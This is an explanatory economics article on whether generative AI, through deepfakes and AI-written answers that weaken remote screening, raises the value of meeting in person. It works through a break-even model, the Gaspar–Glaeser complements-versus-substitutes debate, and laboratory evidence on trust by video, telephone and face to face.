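# Whether generative AI raises the economic premium on physical presence

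## What is the economic premium on physical presence?

The economic premium on physical presence is the most a party would pay to hold an exchange in person instead of by the best available remote means. Suppose an employer has one finalist left for a job, and flying the finalist in for the day would cost $600 more than a video interview, counting fares, a hotel and staff time. If the employer would pay up to $800 extra to meet in person, its premium is $800 and it pays for the trip. At a premium of $400, it would interview by video instead. The premium is specific to one party and one exchange. The same employer might put it at zero for a temporary data-entry job and at several thousand dollars for a finance director.

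With generative AI, software that produces text, sound, images or video on request, a candidate can appear in a video interview with another person's face or read out answers that a language model wrote seconds earlier. Video interviews are as cheap as before, but employers learn less from them, which affects the choice between interviewing remotely and in person.

Face-to-face contact here means interaction between people in the same place at the same time, so a video call does not count. Collins, Evans and colleagues make the same distinction in *The Face-to-Face Principle* (2022). They noticed during the pandemic that some people had begun to call video meetings "face to face", and they prefer "imitation face to face". The premium on physical presence is relative to the best remote option, so it falls when video gets better and rises when people can fake video.

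The premium on physical presence is easy to confuse with a looser, widely made claim that AI will make human involvement more valuable. The World Economic Forum (2026) suggested that as machines make information abundant, trust, credibility and belonging may become more important sources of value, and pointed to companies that still hold conferences. The economist Tyler Cowen told Fortune (2026) that he had moved two-thirds of his working time towards mentoring, public speaking and other human-facing work, and praised Alex Imas, a behavioural economist who expects the "relational aspect" of work to become scarce and valuable. These claims mostly compare humans with machines, whereas the premium compares being there in person with being remote. A therapist on a video call provides a human relationship without being physically present, while people in an examination hall are present but hardly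 interact. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as the cost of doing a task falls towards zero, value moves to verifiable identity and a verified track record. An employer could check both from another continent, so that argument, if right, might lower the premium on presence as easily as raise it.

### Value, share and number

The value of a meeting, the share of exchanges that people hold in person, and the number of meetings can move in different directions, though talk of meetings "coming back" tends to confuse them. Gaspar and Glaeser explain in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* that when telecommunications improve, some relationships move online, but people also take on more contacts, many of which lead to meetings. Suppose a consultancy has 100 clients and meets 40 of them. If better video lets it serve 200 clients and it meets 50, the number of meetings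 rises by a quarter while the share falls from 40% to 25%.

Neither figure measures what a meeting is worth. If the consultancy has dropped its routine visits and kept the hard negotiations, its average meeting is now more valuable, even though it would pay no more than before for any particular one. *Clean Evidence on Face-to-Face* (Frank 2009), a survey of laboratory experiments, quotes a similar suggestion by Sylvie Charlot and Gilles Duranton that better telecommunications may confine meetings to the highest-quality interactions. The value of meeting can also rise without anyone travelling, as when the employer's premium climbs from $100 to $500 but the trip costs $600.

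Business travel spending alone is weak evidence of the size of the premium on physical presence. The Global Business Travel Association expects companies to spend a record $1.71 trillion in 2026, up 7.2% on the year, but to take only 1.3% more trips, about 1.84 billion, according to Hotel Dive (2026). The association attributes the extra spending to higher transport and travel prices. Spending per trip would be roughly $930, nearly 6% more than the year before. This price is only a lower bound on the premium, because anyone who freely chose to pay it thought the meeting was worth at least that much. Inflation also makes spending harder to compare across years. The association had forecast a nominal high for 2025 that was still 14% below the pre-pandemic level in real terms, according to Northstar Meetings Group's *GBTA Projects Slower Business Travel Growth in 2025-'26* (2025).

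### What people get from meeting

Well before generative AI, economists had an account of why people meet in person. Storper and Venables (2004) argue in *Buzz* that face-to-face contact is an efficient way to communicate, helps solve incentive problems, lets people socialise and learn, and motivates them.

Face-to-face communication is efficient because it is fast. Two people in a room can send and receive signals at the same time, so a speaker who sees a frown can correct a misunderstanding mid-sentence. Storper and Venables think this matters most where information is imperfect, changes quickly and is hard to write down.

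Incentive problems arise when one side would profit from hiding what it knows. Frank describes an experiment by Valley, Moag and Bazerman in which a buyer and a seller haggled over a firm whose true value only the seller knew. In the taped face-to-face negotiations, one of the 14 sellers lied about the value, compared with 55% of sellers by telephone and 33% in writing. The sample of 14 is small, but the gap is large. A trip to meet in person can also signal commitment, since an e-mail takes too little time and money to show any.

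Socialising and learning are the slower process of getting to know people well enough to join, and stay in, the circles where they share useful information. Motivation is the most direct of the four, because simply being among others makes people work harder.

Storper and Venables call the combined effect "buzz". In *Face-to-Face, Buzz and Knowledge Bases*, the geographers Asheim, Coenen and Vang object that the word covers the means, sources and effects of communication. They use "face-to-face" for the deliberate exchange of complex tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, and "buzz" for rumours, recommendations and trade gossip, which can also spread through a mailing list. They argue that film and publishing depend heavily on both, while engineers and scientists need the meetings much more than the gossip. If they are right, some of the benefits Storper and Venables attribute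 to meeting in person are available at a distance, and the premium should differ considerably between trades.

Meeting in person can also make an exchange go worse. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß found that responders with 10 seconds to decide refused 78% of offers, compared with 40% for those with 100 seconds. Frank infers that in-person bargaining may break down more often because it calls for quick reactions. This inference is indirect, and the experiment with the firm's hidden value found the opposite pattern, with 57% of in-person talks ending in a deal that benefited both sides, compared with 22% of written ones.

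The list from 2004 omits a fifth function, proof of who is present, perhaps because it hardly seemed worth listing. Leamer and Storper (2001), in *The Economic Geography of the Internet Age*, wrote that the internet allows "conversations" but not "handshakes". They were concerned with the understanding and trust that complicated messages require, not with whether the voice on the line was human. When a job candidate visits the office, staff can compare the candidate's face with a passport, and later with the person who turns up for work. They can also see whether anyone or anything is feeding the candidate answers.

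Presence is much weaker proof of honesty. Ockenfels and Selten had pairs of people bargain over 30 German marks. One person in each pair might have a hidden cost of 12 marks, and could gain by claiming to have it. Onlookers earned money for guessing correctly who had the cost. Excluding cases where the deal itself gave the answer away, such as an extremely quick agreement, they did slightly worse than chance. Frank rates the evidence overall on spotting lies in person as negative or inconclusive. People may well lie less in person, but observers do not seem to catch the lies that remain. Collins and colleagues, who otherwise make a strong case for meeting in person, concede that confidence tricksters also depend on it.

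### How AI weakens remote exchange

Impersonation, or pretending to be another real or invented person, makes it harder to prove who is present. AI makes impersonation easier through deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that imitates a particular person or hides the real one. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that they struggled to tell real applicants from fake or AI-generated ones. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers had added an extra human interview. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the problem, and a human interview can be a video call, so the survey is better evidence of worry than of a return to the office. In October, The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) described new security features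 and identity checks as a depressing result of an AI arms race in recruitment.

In AI-assisted performance, a real, correctly identified person passes off an AI's answers as their own, which a passport check does not prevent. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reported an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised AI use. Because that figure combines suspected with confirmed cases, and AI use with other misconduct, it can't be used to estimate how many candidates cheat. A Manchester recruiter told the same outlet that delays, filler phrases and unnatural language reveal AI use. Faster and better tools will presumably remove some of those signs.

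Large numbers of easily produced messages cause problems even if every sender is genuine. On the platform Freelancer.com, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, the researcher Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. A tailored, well-written letter used to give employers a cheap way to narrow the list, but it helps much less once anybody can produce one with AI. Employers still need a cheap filter, because inviting all 60 applicants to a meeting at $600 each would cost $36,000.

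*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which 343 people wrote job or start-up pitches and 801 judged them. When the writers could use ChatGPT, the judges were 4–9% less accurate at telling experts from non-experts, and their demand for costlier evidence rose by about 6–9%. That evidence was a third-party background check or market study, neither of which involves meeting anyone. Judges became more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. The experiments date from 2023, and today's models write far better, but whether the loss of accuracy is now greater depends on whether the newer models help experts or non-experts more.

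### When a meeting pays

A single sum can combine the ordinary benefits of meeting with the value of proving who is there. Let q be the chance that the counterpart is false, either an impostor or someone whose apparent skill belongs to an AI. A genuine exchange is worth vF face to face and vR remotely. A false counterpart causes a loss of L if accepted and no loss if caught. The chance of catching one is dF face to face and dR remotely, and an impostor who finds an excuse not to travel counts as caught. The extra cost of meeting face to face is c.

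The expected value of the remote exchange is (1−q)vR − qL(1−dR). In person it is (1−q)vF − qL(1−dF) − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Meet in person if

**(1−q)(vF−vR) + qL(dF−dR) > c**

The left-hand side is the premium. Storper and Venables' four functions fall mostly under vF−vR, which can be negative. Proof of who is present is part of dF−dR.

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a false hire would cost an employer $100,000. Meeting finalists in person costs an extra $600 each and raises the chance of detecting a false one by 80 percentage points. Interviewing a genuine candidate is worth the same in person or remotely. If 1% of finalists are false, the meeting is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $800, which is more than it costs. At 0.5%, it is worth only $400. The break-even fraud rate, the share of false counterparts above which meeting in person is worth the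 extra cost, is $600 ÷ (0.8 × $100,000) = 0.75%.

The table changes one assumption at a time, with L fixed at $100,000.

| Illustrative case | dF−dR | vF−vR | c | Break-even fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case above | 0.8 | $0 | $600 | 0.75% |
| Video interview catches most fakes | 0.1 | $0 | $600 | 6% |
| Meeting has $300 of ordinary benefits | 0.8 | $300 | $600 | 0.38% |
| Visit costs as much as an average business trip | 0.8 | $0 | $930 | 1.16% |

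The row on video interviews matters most for AI. When a video call exposes nearly as many fakes as a visit does, flying finalists in makes sense only if at least about one in 17 is false. When the call no longer exposes fakes, one in 133 is enough. AI can therefore raise the premium by lowering dR, even if the number of fraudsters stays the same. It can also raise q by making fakes easier to attempt and by undermining the written screening that used to keep weak candidates out of the final round. Better remote tools lower the premium by raising vR, and a digital credential that employers could check remotely would lower it by raising dR.

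In practice, q is hard to estimate. A firm that interviews 20 finalists a year should expect a false one every five years if q is 1%, and every ten years if q is 0.5%. These two rates give opposite answers in the example, but the firm could go a decade without learning from its own experience which rate applies.

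## Did cheaper communication reduce face-to-face contact in the past?

In the 1990s many writers expected cheap communication to make it matter far less where people lived and worked. Cairncross, in *Byte ride to everywhere*, called this the "death of distance". The price of a three-minute call from London to New York fell from £3.30 in 1986 to under 63p by the time her book on the subject came out. She argued that distance would eventually not affect the price of communicating, and that any job done with a keyboard and a screen could be done anywhere. A company in Barbados was already processing claim forms for American insurers.

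The futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that work would return to the home, or "electronic cottage", and that office towers would become "ghostly warehouses" or flats, according to Michigan Public (2021). In 1995 the technology writer George Gilder forecast that "we are headed for the death of cities" (quoted in Moss, 1998, *Technology and Cities*).

Moss thought such forecasts rested on untested assumptions, including that people always handle information more efficiently electronically and that they care little about the social side of a workplace. Leamer and Storper were doubtful because earlier improvements in transport and communication had let routine work spread out but had also made the rest of production more complex and more dependent on timing. That strengthened the case for agglomeration, the clustering of firms and workers in one place and the productivity they gain from it. In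 *The ‘Death of Distance’*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2005) said that people had "greatly exaggerated" the death of distance, though he was looking mainly at where incomes and trade in services had grown. Cairncross herself came to agree in part, telling Grossman (2019), in *A short history of the future*, that the key thing she had missed was the importance of closeness and the complexity of local supply chains.

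This debate was mostly about location, though, and a city can thrive even if its residents meet less often. Whether cheaper communication reduces meetings depends on how people choose whom to deal with and whether to meet them in person.

### Gaspar and Glaeser's model

Two goods are substitutes if people use less of one when the other gets cheaper, and complements if they use more of it. Gaspar and Glaeser showed why phone calls and meetings might be complements overall, even though a call can replace a visit.

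*Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?* (Cuberes, 2013) describes a model in which each person chooses between working alone and starting a joint project with a partner. After starting a project, the person learns how good the match is, then decides whether to continue, whether to do so electronically or in person, and how much time to spend. An hour of electronic contact produces β<sub>E</sub> units of interaction. An hour in person produces more, β<sub>F</sub>, but only after a fixed set-up time, t<sub>F</sub>, such as a journey. The project returns θf(i), where θ is match quality and i is total interaction. Each extra unit of interaction increases the return, but by less than the one before.

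Because meeting takes set-up time, people meet only when the quality of their match is above a cutoff θ*. Better telecommunications raise β<sub>E</sub>, which raises the cutoff, so some pairs who used to meet now talk online.

Invented numbers illustrate the other half of the argument. Let f(i) = 2√i, β<sub>F</sub> = 5 and t<sub>F</sub> = 4, and value an hour of anyone's time at 1. If each person spends the best amount of time on the project, its net payoff is β<sub>E</sub>θ² online and 5θ² − 4 in person. If better technology raises β<sub>E</sub> from 1 to 3, the value of θ above which people meet in person rises from 1 to about 1.41.

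| Match quality θ | Online, old technology | Online, new technology | In person | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −2.75 | Online before and after |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 4.32 | 3.20 | In person before, online after |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 16.00 | In person before and after |

The middling pair substitutes the new technology for meeting, as expected. But the technology also raises the average payoff of a joint project, from about 6.5 to 7.0 if the three kinds of match are equally likely. Someone who could make 6.8 working alone would have done so under the old technology, but now looks for a partner. One time in three, the partner is an excellent match and the two meet, which they would not have done before.

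In this example, the share of joint projects that involve meeting falls from two-thirds to one-third, so meetings become more common only if the number of joint projects more than doubles. With other numbers, a small increase would be enough. Gaspar and Glaeser could not determine from theory alone whether the total effect was positive or negative. Theory alone also cannot determine whether the total time people spend together rises or falls.

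In a column carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023), the economist Paul Krugman described writing a book on spatial economics with Masahisa Fujita, in Kyoto, and Anthony Venables, in London. They exchanged draft chapters by e-mail, then spent about a week together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to finish it. Krugman thinks that without the internet they probably wouldn't have written the book, and so nobody would have needed to fly to America.

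Panayides and Kern (2005), in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities: An Alternative Analysis*, reached nearly the same conclusions from a simpler model, in which people choose how much of each kind of contact to have. The outcome depends on a cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in meetings when telecommunications become 1% more expensive. Meetings and telecommunications are substitutes if it is positive and complements if it is negative, in which case better telecommunications make cities larger. For example, if calls became 10% cheaper and people therefore held 2% more meetings, the elasticity would be −0.2.

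### What the evidence can show

The best-known tests look at whether people call or write most to those who live nearby, rather than estimating that elasticity. The reasoning is that a pure substitute for meeting would be most useful to people who live far apart. Gaspar and Glaeser cited a study by Moyer which found that, in the mid-1970s, more than 40% of American phone calls went to places within two miles and more than 75% within six. They also reported a regression by Imagawa, which found fewer and shorter calls between Japanese prefectures that were further apart, after allowing for population and income.

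These results fit the idea that people phone those they also meet. *The persistence of social signatures in human communication* (2012) found the same thing for individual relationships. In ten of its twelve statistical models, heavier phone contact was linked with having met more recently, although the models explained only 8–18% of the variation in how long ago people had met.

But neighbours share schools, employers, relatives and local tradesmen, so they would probably both call and meet each other more than distant strangers do, even if each call replaced a visit. Gaspar and Glaeser acknowledged this bias. A pattern at one date also can't show what happened when calls became cheaper. For evidence of change over time, they cited the growth of business travel as new telecommunications spread, and Moss adds that the number of American conventions rose by 11% between 1992 and 1995. However,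 incomes and air services also changed over these years, and Moss notes that some of the extra conventions were about information technology.

Cuberes repeated the distance test with internet traffic on 70 of the busiest routes between cities in 2008. Cities further apart exchanged less data, which he considers compelling evidence that online and face-to-face communication are complements, but the evidence seems weaker than that. The data record traffic between servers, so traffic between New York and Dallas may come from someone in Los Angeles requesting a page from San Francisco. His estimate that users' locations mattered for about 54% of traffic assumes that they mattered for half of all web browsing and streaming. When he added trade between countries to his standard regressions, the distance effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant, although it was usually significant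 when he calculated the errors differently.

A change in travel times provides a better test. *Cities and the Structure of Social Interactions* (2017) combined mobile phone records with such a change, one unrelated to whom people wanted to call, and found that distance strongly reduces contact. If people phone each other less when the journey between them gets longer, their calls were not replacing visits. The study also found that city residents do not have larger networks after accounting for the kind of people who move to cities. This counts against the idea that cities help people accumulate contacts, though city networks did seem to match people better.

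Other evidence is consistent with people using the internet in place of visits. Cuberes cites Canadian research in which heavy internet users spent less time face to face with their household, friends and relatives, and another Canadian study in which e-mail increased in relationships that spanned more than 3,000 miles. *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007) found that more telephone lines per head led to a "more concentrated distribution of city sizes". Cuberes counts this as support for the view that communication technology and face-to-face contact are complements. But in the original paper, the phrase means that cities became more alike in size and economic activity more spread out, which is closer to the death of distance.

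### Who used the new technology

Charlot and Duranton (2006), in *Workplace Communication and Productivity*, found that workers in Paris were more likely than rural workers to communicate by telephone and e-mail. Their data came from a 1997 French survey of 5,583 workers at firms with at least 50 employees. In Paris, 41.7% of workers used the telephone to communicate at work, compared with 24.5% in rural areas. For e-mail, the figures were 31.3% and 13.4%. Face-to-face communication hardly varied, at 86.7% in Paris and 84.6% in rural areas. Rural workers had the fewest people nearby, so they should have used telecommunications most if these mainly replaced meetings.

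This evidence counts against both sides of the debate. Telecommunications did not make up for the isolation of people in remote places, but there is also little sign that city workers met more, as most economic accounts of cities assume. A companion article, *Cities and workplace communication*, finds that working in a city is associated with more communication outside the firm. It also finds that the way workers combine media gives little support to forecasts that calls would replace meetings and make cities obsolete.

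The face-to-face figures show how many workers used each medium, but not how much they used it. Nearly everyone at a firm of 50 people talks to somebody in person, so a Parisian consultant with six client meetings a day would count the same as a rural factory worker who speaks to a foreman each morning. Charlot and Duranton also estimated that about 22% of the wage benefit of working in a large, well-educated city comes through communication, but their measure combines all media and doesn't isolate the value of meeting in person.

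The e-mail figures may also reflect timing. Jed Kolko's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (Boston Fed, 1997) found that American e-mail use was highest in the largest cities, even after allowing for education. Yet between 1985 and 1993, the industries that used e-mail most had moved jobs from large cities to smaller ones, though not to the countryside. Kolko suggested that a new technology spreads first in cities because people hear about it from each other ("One does not discover e-mail on e-mail"), and that it may begin to replace proximity later. If so, a survey from 1997 would support the view that e-mail complements face-to-face contact more strongly than a later survey would.

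Gaspar and Glaeser's conclusion that telecommunications may complement face-to-face contact, or are "at least not a strong substitute" for it, still seems about right. There is fairly good evidence that meetings did not fall sharply. The evidence that cheaper calls caused more meetings is mostly correlational, and even Glaeser, in *Demand for Density?* (2000), called it "mixed" while leaning towards the view that the two are complements.

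### Detroit and New York

The same technology can also have opposite effects on different kinds of work, and averages hide this. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, note that the real cost of a three-minute call between New York and London fell by more than 99% between 1930 and 2000. Over the later part of this period, some old American cities collapsed while others boomed. Average pay in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, was slightly higher than in Manhattan in 1977 but less than 60% of Manhattan's by 2002.

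In their model, people can invent new products, manufacture them, or work in a traditional sector such as farming. City land is scarce and expensive. Manufacturers pay for it because the city has infrastructure and useful knowledge, while inventors need little land and learn most from other inventors nearby. When communication improves, a manager can run a distant factory by phone, so manufacturing moves to cheaper land, which hurts cities that depend on factories.

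Cheaper communication helps a city of inventors in two ways. Factories leave, which frees up land, and production gets cheaper, which makes each new idea more profitable. More people therefore go into inventing, and they teach each other more because they are close together. Urban property prices fall while factories are still leaving. Once the factories have all gone, further improvements in communication can push prices up if people spend a larger share of their income on advanced goods as these get cheaper. Glaeser and Ponzetto think this may be why prices in New York and Boston fell in the 1970s and rose later.

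They describe their evidence as suggestive. Across 85 metropolitan areas, an extra percentage point of workers in highly educated occupations in 1980 was associated with about 5% more income growth over the next 20 years. Controlling for the share of graduates in the population reduces the estimate by a third. They did not compare cities where communication became cheaper with cities where it did not, and their model assumes that inventors learn more from people nearby.

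If the argument is right, cheaper communication lowered the premium on physical presence for supervising a factory and raised it for working on new ideas. The premium could have risen in Manhattan even if people there held no more meetings, because their meetings could have become more profitable.

### Running the model in reverse

Synthetic media, meaning text, sound, images or video that AI has generated or altered, makes remote contact less reliable. In Gaspar and Glaeser's terms, it lowers β<sub>E</sub>, so their two effects should reverse. In the table above, moving from the new technology back to the old makes the middling pair meet in person again, but the person who could make 6.8 alone stops looking for a partner.

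The number of meetings can be written as

**F = N·s**

where N is the number of relationships and s is the share of them that meet, counting one meeting each. Cheaper calls and e-mail tended to raise N and lower s. Less reliable remote contact should raise s, because some exchanges that used to work by video now need a visit, and may lower N, because people are warier of strangers.

Suppose a firm has 100 business relationships and meets 30% of them in person, for 30 meetings. Deepfakes then make it more careful, so it keeps only 80 relationships but meets 35% of them, for 28 meetings. The share has risen by a sixth, but the firm would need to meet 37.5% of its remaining contacts to get back to 30 meetings. Its premium on presence may have risen for every one of those contacts even though it holds fewer meetings overall.

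If remote contact and face-to-face meetings are complements, making remote contact worse should reduce the number of meetings. People who expect AI to lead to more face-to-face meetings because video calls can no longer be trusted are assuming that the two are substitutes.

But the reversal may not be exact. Cheaper calls helped friends and strangers alike, whereas fakes do most harm between people who don't yet know each other. A firm can ring a longstanding supplier on a number it has used for years, but it has no such number for a company that first wrote last week, so the loss of N should fall mainly on new relationships. A single meeting at the start might also make years of later calls trustworthy, in which case s could rise a good deal without much travel.

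People may also be slow to react. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing tools are widespread. Someone who hasn't noticed that remote contact has become less informative has no reason to change N or s. Some workers evidently have noticed. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyzes 1,250 interviews, argues that AI makes it harder to judge colleagues from what they write and so weakens the trust that collaboration depends on.

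AI also improves remote contact, which pushes in the same direction as earlier communication technologies. Live translation lets a buyer in Brazil negotiate with a factory in Japan when neither speaks the other's language. A firm that gains such contacts may hold more meetings in person but with a smaller share of its contacts, like the consultancy whose client list doubled with better video. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) predicts that AI will both lower communication barriers between cultures and raise the cost of checking what is real. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, think AI's larger economic effect may come from easier communication between consumers and businesses, with software agents dealing with each other on their behalf. That could add very many relationships in which nobody meets.

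To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow the same relationships over time. Comparing the share of contacts who meet in person before and after is misleading, because if the firm simply dropped 20 contacts it had never met, its share would rise from 30% to 37.5% without any extra trips. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of remote contact's reliability from that of travel costs, which change N on their own. When Southwest Airlines opened cheap routes, collaborations between the scientists they newly connected rose by about 50%, according to the NBER Digest's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018).

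Researchers could compare firms that had suffered a deepfake fraud with firms that had not, in the same trade and with similar travel costs. Calendars and e-mail records would show which contacts each firm dropped, kept online or began to visit in person. Relationships that never start are harder to count because they leave almost no trace. The share of first messages from strangers that people answer would be a rough substitute, if researchers could tell how many of the strangers were real.

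## How much more do people trust each other in person than by video?

In a laboratory, researchers can give similar groups of strangers the same problem and change only how they talk to each other, which is hard to do with real firms. Most of these experiments use games played for money, in which the group earns the most if the players trust each other, but each player can earn more by letting the others down.

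One widely used example is the public-goods game. Frank describes a version by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which five players each have 10 units of money and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the total by 0.4 and pays that amount to every player. Each player ends with 10 if everyone keeps their money and 20 if everyone puts it all in. But if one player keeps 10 while the others put in everything, the pot pays each player 16, and the one who kept 10 ends with 26. Each unit a player puts in brings that player back only 0.4, so a selfish player gives nothing.

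Players gave an average of 2.9 units when they could not communicate, 7.6 when they could e-mail each other before each round, and 9.99 when they could talk in person. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried a game in which giving everything was the best choice even for a selfish player, and there e-mail worked as well as meeting. So the groups that met in the first game probably did not give more just because they understood the rules better.

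However, e-mail is rarely the best remote alternative to a meeting. *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation* (Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann, 2003) compared more channels in a game with four players and ten rounds. According to Frank, players gave 48% of their money when they played anonymously, 57% after talking by audio, 93% after talking by video and 97% after talking in person. The difference between video and talking in person was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between audio and anonymous play. The groups said much the same things on every channel. Showing players photographs of each other for ten seconds before the game did not help, so it seems to matter that people can see each other while they talk.

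The payoffs of the five-player game give a rough idea of what these differences are worth. On average, each player ends that game with 10 units plus the average contribution. If a unit were worth $100 and groups cooperated as much as they did in the experiment with four players, each player would make $1,970 after meeting, $1,930 after a video call and $1,480 with no communication. Each player would therefore make $490 more by meeting than by not communicating, but only $40 more than by video.

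Few experiments have made this comparison. Walther (2025), in *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior*, reviewed 21 experiments, but only five compared video with meeting in person, and three of those were about creativity. The other two, one by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann and one by Rockmann and Northcraft (2008), were about cooperation. Rockmann and Northcraft had mixed results. In one of their games, video groups cooperated about as much as groups that met. In the other, they cooperated less than groups that met and no more than groups that used text. But the video picture changed only every three or four seconds, so the poor result may not apply to a modern call.

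### Slower and more fragile trust

Groups can finish a game with similar results after playing it differently. In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) had groups of three strangers play 30 rounds of a game called Daytrader. Each player has 30 tokens to invest each round. A token invested alone pays 2. A token invested with the group pays 3, split equally among the three players, so the investor gets back only 1. If everyone invests with the group, each player makes 90 tokens, compared with 60 if everyone invests alone. A player who invests alone while the other two invest with the group makes 120 and leaves them with 60 each. Every five rounds, the player who has earned the most also gets a bonus of 90 tokens, which makes it tempting to keep even a few tokens out of the group investment.

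The groups talked after every fifth round. Those using text chat earned significantly less than the rest, but total earnings did not differ significantly among the groups that talked in person, by video or by telephone. The in-person groups cooperated at a high level from their first discussion onwards, while the video and telephone groups took longer to reach that level. Cooperation in the remote groups also fell more between discussions, typically because one player broke an agreement and the others retaliated. Bos and colleagues call these effects "delayed trust" and "fragile trust". Their statistical tests seem to treat each round as a separate observation, although a group's behaviour in one round depends heavily on the round before, so the pattern is probably less certain than the tests suggest.

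If the pattern is real, the premium should be higher for a single deal than for a long relationship. Two firms that expect to work together for years can build trust slowly over video, but a buyer who has to rely on a new seller once, next week, can't.

The telephone groups did as well as the video groups, although the researchers used cheap conference phones and an elaborate video setup. Each player on video saw each partner on a separate screen, with near eye contact, and could tell when the other two were looking at each other. The telephone result is hard to reconcile with the finding that audio barely helped in the public-goods game. The difference may be that the Daytrader groups talked five times, whereas the public-goods groups talked only once, before the first round, and repeated conversation may make up for not seeing anyone.

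### One earlier meeting

In *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts* (Rocco, 1996), groups of six played a cooperation game for 28 rounds, with breaks for discussion after rounds 10, 15 and 20. Three groups talked in person for ten minutes at each break, and cooperated steadily after the first break. Six groups had 30 minutes on an e-mail list instead. They made agreements, but one or two players then broke them and others followed. Some of these groups became so frustrated that they explicitly agreed not to cooperate.

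Three more groups also used e-mail, but had done a team-building exercise in person the day before. They cooperated steadily from the second discussion until the end. Rocco attributes the slight delay to inexperience with e-mail. Members of these groups often wrote about "us" and "our interest", and didn't threaten each other as members of the groups that had never met did.

This result is encouraging for people who would rather travel once than every month. But it comes from only twelve groups, and the groups that had never met did no team-building exercise. The exercise might have worked just as well over video. If so, the benefit came from having a shared history, and the premium on that first meeting would be small.

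Other experiments differ on how long the effect of a meeting lasts. Frank describes a public-goods game by Bochet, Page and Putterman in which some groups talked in person for five minutes before the first round. They gave 96% of their money on average over ten rounds, and still gave 78% in the last. Groups that used a chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7 gave 81% on average and 52% in the last round. One short meeting raised contributions more than three online chats, though the experimenters also blocked any chat message that identified a player. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's game, by contrast, contributions fell quickly once the discussions stopped after round 8, and ended at the level of groups that had never communicated. Frank suggests this was because the players had not expected any more rounds.

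An early meeting may also help for reasons other than trust. Walther describes a 2025 experiment by Grund and colleagues in which pairs worked on two rounds of a creative task. In the second round, pairs that had worked in person at least once came up with better ideas than pairs that had used video from home throughout, mainly because they produced more very unusual ones. Differences in trust did not explain this. The comparison is slightly unfair to video, because the pairs in the laboratory worked alongside other pairs while those at home worked alone.

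If a first meeting in person has a lasting effect on trust, it is cheap, because a $600 trip spread over five years of monthly calls adds only $10 to the cost of each call.

### Trusting the right people

The advantage of meeting in person is smaller in experiments that measure trust between two people. In a standard trust game, a sender has $10 and can pass any amount of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020), in *Communication, Expectations and Trust*, first let players communicate in groups of four for ten minutes. Senders then passed on an average of $9.17 after talking in person, $8.42 after using Facebook and $9.83 after using anonymous text chat, compared with $6.17 without any communication. With only 12 senders for each channel, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference,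 but it gives no sign that meeting in person was better. An experiment by Brucks and Levav, which Walther also covers, found that pairs who had worked together by video trusted each other as much as pairs who had worked together in person.

Higher trust is useful only if the other person deserves it. *Nonverbal content and swift trust* (Babutsidze, Hanaki and Zylbersztejn, 2020) tested this with a game in which a player either takes a safe €5 or trusts a partner. A trusted partner can roll a die, which gives the partner €10 and the player a five-in-six chance of €12, or refuse to roll, keep €14 and leave the player with nothing. The researchers filmed 41 partners making short statements to an audience of players, then gave new players the same words as video, sound or a transcript.

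Seeing and hearing their partners made players more trusting. They chose to trust in 49% of cases with video, 44% with sound and 37% with a transcript. The original audience, who were in the room, chose to trust in 40% of cases, which was not significantly different from any of the others. Video did not make players better at choosing whom to trust, since they trusted 49.2% of the partners who had decided to roll and 48.8% of those who had not.

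### Lying, and spotting lies

People seem to lie less in person. In Valley, Moag and Bazerman's experiment on selling a firm, sellers lied about its value most often by telephone and least often in person. Each share was worth between $0 and $100 to the seller, and 50% more to the buyer. If a buyer offers $60 without knowing the value, the seller accepts only if the share is worth less than $60 to them. The average share sold at that price is therefore worth $30 to the seller and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Any other blind offer also loses money on average, so the buyer gains a lot from an honest answer.

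Buyers lost money in 48% of telephone negotiations, compared with 24% of meetings and 26% of written exchanges. A telephone call conveys more information than a letter, so honesty does not simply increase with the amount of information a channel conveys. Only 14 of the meetings were taped, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of lying in person runs up to about 34%. That upper limit is well below the telephone rate (55%) but about the same as the written rate (33%). *I Can't Lie to Your Face* found that even a minimal face-to-face interaction made people more honest than an anonymous one, apparently because it made them think more about whether lying was wrong. Neither experiment had a video group, so they can't show whether people lie more by video than in person.

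People are poor at judging whether someone is lying by looking them in the eye, although this is another popular reason for meeting. Ockenfels and Selten (1998) found in *An Experiment on the Hypothesis of Involuntary Truth-Signalling in Bargaining* that onlookers could not reliably tell which bargainers had a hidden cost. The bargainers, who sat opposite each other, were right about their opponent only 52% of the time. Half of the 24 people who said they had a cost were lying, and onlookers believed the liars slightly more often (55%) than the truth-tellers (47%).

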